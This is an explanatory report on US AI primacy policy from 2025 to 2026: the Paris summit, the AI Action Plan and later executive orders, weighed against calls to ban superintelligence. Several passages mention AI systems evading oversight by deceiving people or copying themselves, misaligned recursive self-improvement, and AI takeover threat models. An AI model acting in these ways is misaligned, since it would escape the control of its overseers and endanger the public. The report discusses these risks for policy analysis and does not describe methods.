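# American AI primacy since 2025 and the case for forgoing superintelligence

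## What is AI primacy, and what would forgoing superintelligence mean?

AI primacy is the aim of being and staying ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence. It has been the declared policy of the United States since January 2025, and the White House turned it into a programme in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. American officials mostly have China in mind as the rival. Over the same period, a large and mixed group of scientists and public figures has asked governments to forgo superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Many want a ban until researchers can show that superintelligence is safe, while others would never allow it. Both positions seem to conflict with a policy of staying first, but how much depends on what "first" and "forgo" mean, and people on both sides use the words loosely.

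### Primacy and competition

The word "primacy" comes from the study of grand strategy, which deals with how a state uses military and other means to keep itself secure. In *Competing Visions for U.S. Grand Strategy* (1996–97), the political scientists Barry Posen and Andrew Ross sorted US options after the Cold War into four. Neo-isolationists wanted the country to defend itself and do little else abroad. Selective engagement meant working to keep the great powers at peace with one another, and cooperative security meant acting mainly through international institutions. Advocates of primacy held that peace depends on the United States being so powerful that no other state tries to match it. Posen and Ross observed that, in this view, the United States must stand alone in first place rather than be first among equals.

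The usual example is a Pentagon draft from early 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved. Officials under Defense Secretary Dick Cheney were writing the Defense Planning Guidance, an internal document that the armed services use to plan and budget. According to the National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), which collects the declassified drafts, the first goal was "to prevent the reemergence of a new rival" for world power. The drafters counted friendly powers in Japan and Western Europe as possible rivals, and hoped to look after their interests well enough that they would feel no need to challenge American leadership. They also wanted ways to deter competitors from "even aspiring to a larger regional or global role", as quoted in Militarist Monitor's *1992 Draft Defense Planning Guidance*. An earlier draft had called for staying a "generation ahead"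 in new weapons technology. The historian Hal Brands, in *Choosing Primacy* (2018), describes the result as a blueprint for keeping and extending the "unchallenged supremacy" that the United States had gained from the Soviet collapse.

Someone leaked the draft to the press that March, and White House and State Department officials called it "dumb". Some analysts warned that its tone might push other powers to buy advanced weapons and catch up. It is still a standard objection to primacy that a country gives others a reason to become rivals when it announces that it will tolerate none. Cheney's staff removed the phrase about a new rival but, according to the National Security Archive, kept most of the ideas in softer words. The draft also had admirers, including the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who asked what the alternative was and pictured Japanese aircraft carriers patrolling the Strait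 of Malacca and a nuclear Germany dominating Europe. Neither came about, but the United States kept its military lead, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened without it.

Primacy is a more demanding aim than competing. A country that competes in AI wants good models and profitable companies, and it can have both while another country does just as well. Primacy requires staying ahead, so a tie counts as failure. The measure of success is the frontier lead, the time by which one country's most capable AI is ahead of another's. If the American lead over China shrinks from a year to a month, the policy is failing, however much American AI improved in the meantime. The aim is also never permanently achieved, because a lead won this year can be lost the next.

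Still, the aim is relative. It requires the United States to be ahead of China, but does not by itself require superintelligence or any other particular level of capability. The United States could stop short of superintelligence and still be first if everyone else stopped at a lower level. But others may not stop, and a fixed limit gives whoever is behind time to catch up.

### Superintelligence, and how near it is

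The words "virtually all" in the definition mean that a superintelligent system must outperform the best humans across a broad range of tasks. Chess computers, which have beaten the best human players for decades, do not qualify, and neither would a system that outdid every mathematician but could not run a business.

Since September 2026, American officials have used "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI of any kind, which is not what this report means by superintelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use. The achievements listed on the web page *Lead the World in SI*, also from the White House, include an "SI Challenge" for schoolchildren and a plan "to maintain U.S. SI dominance". The plan is the AI Action Plan under a new name, but a reader could mistake it for a promise to build superintelligence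 first. Similarly, an official who hears of a proposal to ban superintelligence may take it for a proposal to ban AI.

As of December 2026 nobody has built superintelligence, but AI already does much of the work of improving AI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic, a leading American developer, was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

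That estimate changed several forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is superintelligence or close to it. As recently as April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported a median of mid-2028 in Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for an easier milestone, AI that a company would value above its entire staff of software engineers.

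This forecast rests on uncertain evidence. Lifland and colleagues, who work at a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, name the METR report as their biggest single source, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues put the part due to AI at 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. Either AI sped up work more than the model predicted or the 1.7 estimate is too high. They tried to find out where the model went wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations give similar dates, though, putting the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

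Others who follow the field have moved in the same direction, though not as far. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but notes that there are many sceptics. Superintelligence between 2027 and 2030 is therefore a serious possibility, though it is not a settled expectation. The 2027 forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so it is not evidence that a slowdown is impossible.

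### Why some people want it forgone

Much of the case for forgoing superintelligence starts from alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. No one has a proven way to do this for a system much more capable than its makers. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align even a superhuman AI researcher. If a misaligned one designed its own successors, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, each generation could pass its faults to the next while people understood less and less of the process.

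The fear that follows is loss of control, and some people at the companies concerned share it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine that humanity could "maintain control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". His warning leaves room for constrained self-improvement, so it supports guardrails (rules on how developers build or use AI that do not cap how capable it may become) at least as well as it supports forgoing superintelligence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further and, by Mowshowitz's account, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

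Concentration of power is a separate worry because it could happen even if alignment succeeds. If a superintelligence did exactly what its owner wanted, that company or government would have workers and soldiers who never refuse an order, and would no longer need the consent of the people who do those jobs now. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal from October 2025, lists "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control" alongside human extinction. For anyone persuaded by this argument, keeping the most capable AI in one country's hands is part of the danger, even if that country is their own.

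Another argument is addressed to people who care mainly about America's lead in AI. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the model itself. If so, the United States would have taken the risk of building it, and China would also benefit from the result.

Forgoing superintelligence would mean giving up any benefits that only it could provide, but its advocates hope to get many benefits from other AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the press release for the appeal, describes a future in which AI tools help solve pressing problems without being superintelligent. The case for a ban depends heavily on whether such tools can deliver most of the benefit, which nobody knows yet. If the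 most important cures require superintelligence, a ban would delay them, and people would die each year it lasted. If ordinary AI can find those cures, a ban would do much less harm.

### Four kinds of limit

People who say "stop" can mean quite different limits, which vary in what they cap, what would end them, and whether they depend on what the rival does. A government committed to primacy might accept one and reject another.

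Superintelligence is defined by what it can do, which can be measured only once it exists. A workable limit would therefore probably have to cap something earlier, such as the computing power used to train a model or the pace of research. Even a strict requirement to test models before release would be a guardrail rather than a limit, because a developer could fully comply and still build superintelligence.

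The answers to the other two questions give four kinds of limit.

| Kind of limit | What ends it | Does it depend on the rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | A date or event, after which development goes on | Not necessarily |
| Rival-contingent restraint | The rival stops keeping it | Yes |
| Safety-contingent ban | Success in a stated test of safety or public consent | Not necessarily |
| Permanent ceiling | Nothing | Not necessarily |

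In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a temporary delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group's researchers want to delay superintelligence to 2040 because they think people cannot prevent it but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready. Proposals can also combine different kinds of restraint. In November, the same group called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and once an agreement is in place, each party's restraint may come to depend on the others'.

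The 1992 papers contain an example of restraint that depends on a rival. In the redraft that followed the leak, Cheney's staff raised the prospect of dropping the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union had limited their defences against each other's missiles. The treaty had secured Soviet restraint, but the Soviet Union had dissolved three months earlier.

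The Statement on Superintelligence is the best-known call for a safety-contingent ban. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The prohibition covers development, so a company could not build superintelligence in private and wait for permission to release it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a less strict ban, lasting until the technology "can be deployed safely".

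The signatories are an unusual mix, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the institute's polling found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo. A campaign's own poll deserves some caution, but on those figures the condition of public buy-in is far from met.

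The Statement is short and leaves open who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists and which public has to consent. It mentions no country. Read literally, the ban would bind American companies whether or not Chinese ones stopped, which is what a believer in primacy would object to first.

It also does not ask for a permanent ceiling, though a ban with conditions could last just as long if nobody ever met them. Unlike a permanent ceiling, a conditional ban gives developers a test to work towards. Which of the two makes sense depends on the reason for wanting a limit. Someone who fears only misalignment has no reason to keep the ban once researchers have solved alignment. But solving alignment would not reassure someone who fears what an obedient superintelligence would let its owner do, because the solution is what would make the system obedient.

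## What did the United States reject at the Paris summit?

In February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, the United States declined to sign the closing declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Vice President JD Vance used his speech there to set out the new administration's approach to AI. The declaration contained no limit on how capable AI may become, so declining to sign it was not a rejection of such a limit. In Paris and over the following year, American officials rejected European-style regulation, safety as the main concern of AI policy, and international authority over AI.

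### What governments had agreed before Paris

The Paris summit was the third in a series. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and worried, among other things, that people might fail to control them. They thought international cooperation was the best way to address many of these risks, but promised little beyond studying them and developing policies at home.

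The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more specific agreement. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. Their examples included a model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They wanted proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. The United States signed the agreement, but China, which took part in the talks, did not.

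Sixteen AI companies also pledged in Seoul to "not develop or deploy" a model if they could not keep its risks within their thresholds, as quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. The pledge was voluntary, and each company would decide for itself which risks were intolerable. Still, it was the closest either summit came to a safety-contingent ban, because a company that kept its word would not build a dangerous model until it could make the model safe.

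### Vance's speech

The move away from safety began before Vance arrived. France had renamed the event the "AI Action Summit", and President Emmanuel Macron used it to attract investment, announcing more than €109 billion in commitments. In *France's AI Action Summit*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli describes a deliberate shift towards optimism and AI adoption.

Vance went further, telling the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he mainly argued that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, comparable to the one that followed the steam engine, but that it would never happen if overregulation stopped innovators from taking risks. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, but by building power plants and chip factories.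 He neither disputed nor mentioned the catastrophic risks that the United States had acknowledged at Bletchley, so he described the harm that too much caution could do without comparing it with the harm from too little.

Vance also said that the people demanding the strictest rules are very often those who already dominate the market, and that governments should ask whether a safety rule would serve the public or the incumbent. His example was the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. He said small firms must pay endless compliance costs or risk huge fines, and some block European users instead. The complaint is reasonable for rules that cost a small firm almost as much as a large one. It is less convincing against a cap on the most capable models, which would mainly restrain the few companies rich enough to train them and would give smaller rivals time to catch up. A company may also be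 right about a danger even if it would profit from the remedy.

Vance said that the United States has every part of the "AI stack", the layers of technology from chip design through algorithms to finished applications. He promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in America with American chips. He summed up the primacy doctrine by saying that the country leads in AI and "our administration plans to keep it that way". He also promised to close "pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He therefore accepted that some AI capabilities are dangerous, but his remedy was to keep them from hostile governments.

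He ended with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". The comparison works for misuse, where the danger depends on who holds the weapon, but not for loss of control, because a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a sabre, would have aims of its own and would be dangerous whichever country built it.

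Vance invited other countries to work with the United States and follow its light regulation, but said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also warned against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes, which Caroli takes as a hint at China. He supported some international rules, saying that building trust would take "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it.

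Vance made one direct concession on safety near the end of his speech, when he said his approach did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but "focus matters". He did not say which concerns would remain. He had earlier supported protecting children from online predators and promised to guard American AI and chips against theft and misuse, both of which call for guardrails.

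Vance never mentioned superintelligence. He predicted that AI would make workers more productive and "will never replace human beings", which is hard to reconcile with superintelligence arriving. The speech is good evidence that the administration wanted to lead in AI and disliked regulation, but weak evidence of what it would do about a technology that Vance did not seem to expect.

### The declaration that Washington did not sign

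The declaration was mild. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories wanted to widen access to AI, make it "safe, secure and trustworthy", avoid market concentration, improve AI's effects on work and the environment, and strengthen international cooperation. Their practical steps included a platform for public-interest AI projects and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. But they did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm or adopt thresholds, although governments had meant to have proposals ready by then. The statement covered only civil uses of AI, according to a note in the Digital Watch Observatory's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

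Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan and many of America's European allies signed.

Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its refusal, so its reasons are known only at second hand. Caroli writes that American officials reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in the Times. According to the Times, Washington had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published text omits existential risk but mentions the other two. If the report is right, the United States refused to sign even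 though the text met its demand on existential risk, the one most relevant to superintelligence.

Britain gave almost the opposite reason for not signing. A government spokesperson, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on national security. Downing Street denied following the Americans, but John Tasioulas, a philosopher quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought that Britain's alignment with the United States partly explained the decision.

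The Future of Life Institute, which later published the Statement on Superintelligence, also urged countries not to sign, because it found the declaration vague and unambitious. Since someone who wanted much stricter limits on AI could also have refused to sign, the refusal shows little about American views on limits. What officials said in Paris and afterwards is a better guide.

### Europe's rules, safety and international authority

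Vance's complaint about European regulation was mostly about two laws. He objected to the cost of the GDPR and thought the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, encouraged censorship. Neither law limits how capable AI may become, so a person could agree with both criticisms and still want a ban on superintelligence.

The rejection of safety as the main concern of policy is more relevant, and it showed in the names of institutions. Days after the summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The Trump administration later renamed the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up after the Bletchley summit, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still convenes an international network of safety institutes, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The administration was evidently willing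 to keep some technical cooperation on safety while refusing to make safety the basis of its policy.

Vance had treated safety as a distraction from opportunity but left some room for it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was harsher at the United Nations Security Council in September 2025. He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "ideological fixations" that he considered dangers to progress, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that researchers still do not know how to design AI that will reliably follow instructions and not harm people. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon", according to the United Nations transcript.

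Kratsios also said in the speech that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, which Vance had not said explicitly. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* interpreted this as a refusal of any international oversight. China's representative instead asked for a consensus on global AI governance.

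Kratsios repeated the point at the next summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026. He said "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to suit particular people's needs, and that a focus on "speculative risks" protects incumbents and shuts out developing countries. He also claimed that bureaucracies acting in the name of safety make it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control".

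That last argument deserves some weight, because an international body able to stop any laboratory in the world from training a model would need intrusive powers and could abuse them. But a government or company far ahead of everyone else in AI could also abuse its power, and Kratsios did not discuss that danger.

He did accept regulation at home, saying that rules to protect the public are necessary to earn its trust. The administration wanted Congress to write a national framework covering children, censorship, intellectual property and workers, and he preferred rules for particular uses and industries.

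### How supporters and critics saw it

Supporters welcomed the Paris summit as a break with European caution. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should be restricted until there is good evidence that it is safe. It prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets people build first and deal with problems as they appear. The Free Press contrasted America with Europe, which it described as leading in AI regulation but lacking an actual AI industry.

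A safety-contingent ban on superintelligence is a strong form of the precautionary principle, so Vance's approach, as R Street reads it, conflicts directly with the ban. Permissionless innovation works well when people can correct their mistakes, and the case for a ban is that they might not be able to correct a mistake with superintelligence. Vance's examples, such as privacy law and content moderation, do not help settle that disagreement because mistakes there are usually reversible.

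*Kratsios On AI*, a supportive commentary from the Lexington Institute, summarizes Kratsios's United Nations speech as saying that the United States would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". The phrase is the commentary's own, but it fits the aim of AI primacy, which has no end date.

Critics thought the summit had wasted a rare chance to cooperate. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", and that presentations on company safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city. He argued that the most direct path to losing control of AI is a race in which the leading countries neglect safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". After the United Nations speech, Axios (2025) warned that if AI causes a disaster, the United States may be outside any global agreement on how to respond.

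The critics did not all want the same thing. Tasioulas regretted the American and British refusals but welcomed the shift away from existential threats because he wanted more attention to human rights, sustainability and work.

### Whether a deal with China was still possible

Vance said nothing in Paris that ruled out a bilateral agreement to limit AI. He warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term", but he was advising other countries about whose technology to buy. In New Delhi, Kratsios spoke hopefully of "bilateral diplomacy", by which he meant diplomacy with countries that adopt American AI, not an offer of mutual restraint to Beijing.

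Kratsios objected to bureaucracy, centralised control and the loss of national self-determination. These objections apply to an international body with power over its members. The United States and China could agree on a limit without creating such a body if each enforced the limit on its own companies and watched the other for violations.

In New Delhi, Washington did sign the summit's multilateral declaration, alongside the other rich democracies in the G7, as well as China. Brookings suggests that this may reveal some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. The commitments were soft and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, so signing committed the United States to very little. Still, it shows that the administration objected most firmly to rules that someone else could enforce, rather than to the number of countries involved.

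Ó hÉigeartaigh argued soon after the Paris summit that cooperation on the security risks of the most advanced models would threaten Vance's vision less than broad regulation would, because it would leave most of the economy alone. China, the United States and Britain all want to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and they could start with that. Such cooperation would probably produce guardrails. But to agree to a limit on superintelligence, American officials would also have to take seriously a risk that Kratsios had called an ideological fixation, whether they were negotiating with China alone or at the United Nations.

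## What does the AI Action Plan commit the United States to?

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, commits the United States to leading the world in AI and to building the data centres, chip factories and power supply this requires. It puts no limit on how capable AI may become. Its safety measures are mostly research or voluntary testing. Almost a year later, the Trump administration added a voluntary government review of some models before their release.

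### From executive order to plan

Trump asked for the plan in his first week back in office. In the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14179, he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so. He also had them review everything agencies had done under Joe Biden's 2023 order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI, which he had already revoked, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

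The order lists human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the purposes of dominance. This makes dominance a means, so an official could argue that the policy does not cover AI that threatens human flourishing. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) leaves less room for that argument. It opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a "national security imperative" to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That phrase is close to the "unchallenged supremacy" that Hal Brands found in the Pentagon's 1992 draft.

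Michael Kratsios, David Sacks (then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (as national security adviser) signed the plan's introduction. They describe a race for global dominance that America and its allies must win, as America won the space race, and quote Vance's warning in Paris about onerous regulation. Their main reason for wanting to win is that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

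The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, research and the spread of AI through business, government and the armed forces. The second covers infrastructure such as data centres and the electricity grid. The third, on diplomacy and security, covers selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from adversaries. The White House counted over 90 policy actions, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The text has 103 bullet points, including one printed twice, and 58 are in the innovation pillar.

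All of these are "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies to carry out in the near term. The plan is not a law, and it places no duty on any company unless an agency or Congress acts on it. A later president could drop it.

The White House wants America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", which is a relative aim, like primacy in general. But much of the plan is about using AI rather than making it more capable. The plan describes slow adoption in large organisations, and not necessarily a lack of good models, as what is holding AI back, and it calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. A cap on the most capable models would not prevent the government from training electricians, exporting AI to allies or getting hospitals to use it. But it would conflict with the aim of having the most powerful systems if China did not accept the same cap. It would also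 conflict with a section that prioritises research into new kinds of AI beyond today's language models.

### The safety measures

Five parts of the plan bear on safety, and together they hold 18 of the 103 actions.

| Part of the plan | What federal agencies should do | What AI developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Start a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; give the subject priority in the national research plan; hold a hackathon to find flaws in AI systems | Nothing |
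| Evaluations | Publish guidelines for agencies' own tests; support the science of measuring AI; build testbeds; meet researchers at least twice a year | Nothing |
| Incident response | Add AI to the government's cybersecurity playbooks; encourage people to share information about vulnerabilities | Nothing, though agencies should work with industry on standards |
| National-security testing | Test the most advanced models with their developers; check foreign systems for backdoors; recruit leading AI researchers | Nothing, though agencies should seek their cooperation |
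| Biosecurity | Make federally funded research institutions use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers; help suppliers share data on suspicious customers | Nothing, because the rule applies to research institutions |

In the first part of the plan, the White House admits that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes AI hard to predict and hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan calls for research into interpretability, or how a model arrives at its outputs, and robustness, or how well it withstands inputs designed to mislead it. Both could help with alignment, but the plan's stated reason for the research is that the United States could then use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. The plan sets no budget or deadline for the work and does not require anyone to wait for its results before building a more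 capable model.

The plan's provision for testing frontier models, the most advanced ones, is the closest to what governments had discussed in Seoul. CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, is to lead tests for risks such as cyberattacks and models helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The White House also argues that testing helps the United States compete, because dangers found in American models give a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI is to work "in partnership" with developers, so a company could decline. The plan does not settle what should happen if a test finds something alarming, and a developer would have no duty to fix the model, delay it or tell the public.

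The section on evaluations goes slightly further by encouraging regulators to explore using tests when they apply existing law. For example, a regulator that already oversees medical devices might come to expect certain tests of medical AI. This would create guardrails for particular uses without restricting the underlying general-purpose model.

Incident response assumes that some systems will fail and aims to keep essential services running when they do. This suits a hospital whose AI breaks down or a power company whose AI has been hacked. It offers much less protection against the failure feared by people who want to forgo superintelligence, which is one that leaves nobody able to respond.

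The biosecurity rule is the strictest of the safety measures. AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but that person would still need to get the genetic material, so suppliers are well placed to catch them. The White House wants enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The drafters were willing to make a safety measure compulsory when they thought the danger justified it, so the softer wording elsewhere in the plan was probably deliberate.

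The plan leaves developers to decide whether to release a model. It also encourages open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers cannot recall these models, so if someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, adding guardrails cannot fully undo the mistake.

### What the plan leaves out

The plan never uses the words "superintelligence" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). "Safety" appears once, in "safety-critical". The plan never uses "alignment" in its technical sense, and the nearest use of the word is in an instruction to CAISI to study whether Chinese models agree with Communist Party talking points. The plan does not discuss loss of control, set a capability threshold at which a developer would have to take precautions, or give any condition under which anyone would pause or stop.

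Two passages in the plan come close to the missing subject. In the introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which could include almost anything. The research programme covers "AI control systems". Safety researchers use "AI control" to mean ways to stop a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned, but the plan does not define the term and discusses it mainly as a problem of reliability.

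These omissions mean that the plan contains no ceiling, pause or ban conditional on safety, and also that it does not commit the United States to building superintelligence. However, a promise to have the most powerful systems would push the country in that direction if a rival were close to building it.

The omissions do not show that officials considered a ceiling and rejected it. They were writing for the near term and, like Vance in Paris, may not have expected superintelligence, since they predicted that AI would complement Americans' work rather than replace it. But they almost certainly knew of the risk that people might fail to control advanced AI, because the United States had acknowledged it at Bletchley less than two years earlier. Leaving it out is some evidence that they gave it low priority. Kratsios's speech to the United Nations two months after the plan, which dismissed existential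 risk as an ideological fixation, is much better evidence, at least of his own view.

The administration later began to use the term "super intelligence", but only as a new name for AI. The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, has the slogan "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and repeats the plan's claim about the benefits of the largest AI ecosystem, with "SI" in place of "AI". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that when Trump ordered agencies to use the new term, he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

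### How the administration carried it out

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed orders on data-centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in the government's own AI, all of which appear on the official *AI Action Plan* website. None of these orders limits AI's capabilities. Four later documents are more relevant here.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, in November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort needed to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order gave the department 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one problem, from fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and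 semiconductors.

The Genesis order requires cybersecurity and careful vetting of users. These rules restrict access to the platform and its data, but not how capable the AI on it may become or whether anyone may release a model. If anything, the order encourages more capable AI, because it calls for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and better semiconductors would help developers train larger models.

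The plan proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, but it also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". In December 2025, Trump went further with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws.

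The December order could remove limits that states impose on AI, and it sets none of its own on capability or release. Trump exempted a few subjects from the proposed federal override, including child safety and states' own use of AI. He left room for other exemptions but did not name catastrophic risk. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends largely on courts and Congress. By June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. A bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws.

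Trump's order of 2 June 2026 comes closest to a limit on release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The version he signed was scaled back. Both the May draft and the final text ruled out compulsory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, although some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

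The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the review process. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

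The June order introduced a capability threshold, which the Action Plan lacked. The developer of a model that crosses it is invited to share the model with the government, but can refuse. The threshold concerns hacking ability, so a model could be dangerous in other ways without reaching it. The order also doesn't prevent a company from using a covered model internally during the 30 days, for instance to help design its next model.

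Lawyers who advise companies nevertheless saw the executive order as a change. Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, called it a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a "nearly hands-off approach". Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

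It is hard to tell how voluntary the review is in practice. Officials finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Days before the deadline, Hess (2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*) was still asking what counted as a frontier model and whether companies could really say no. By October the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

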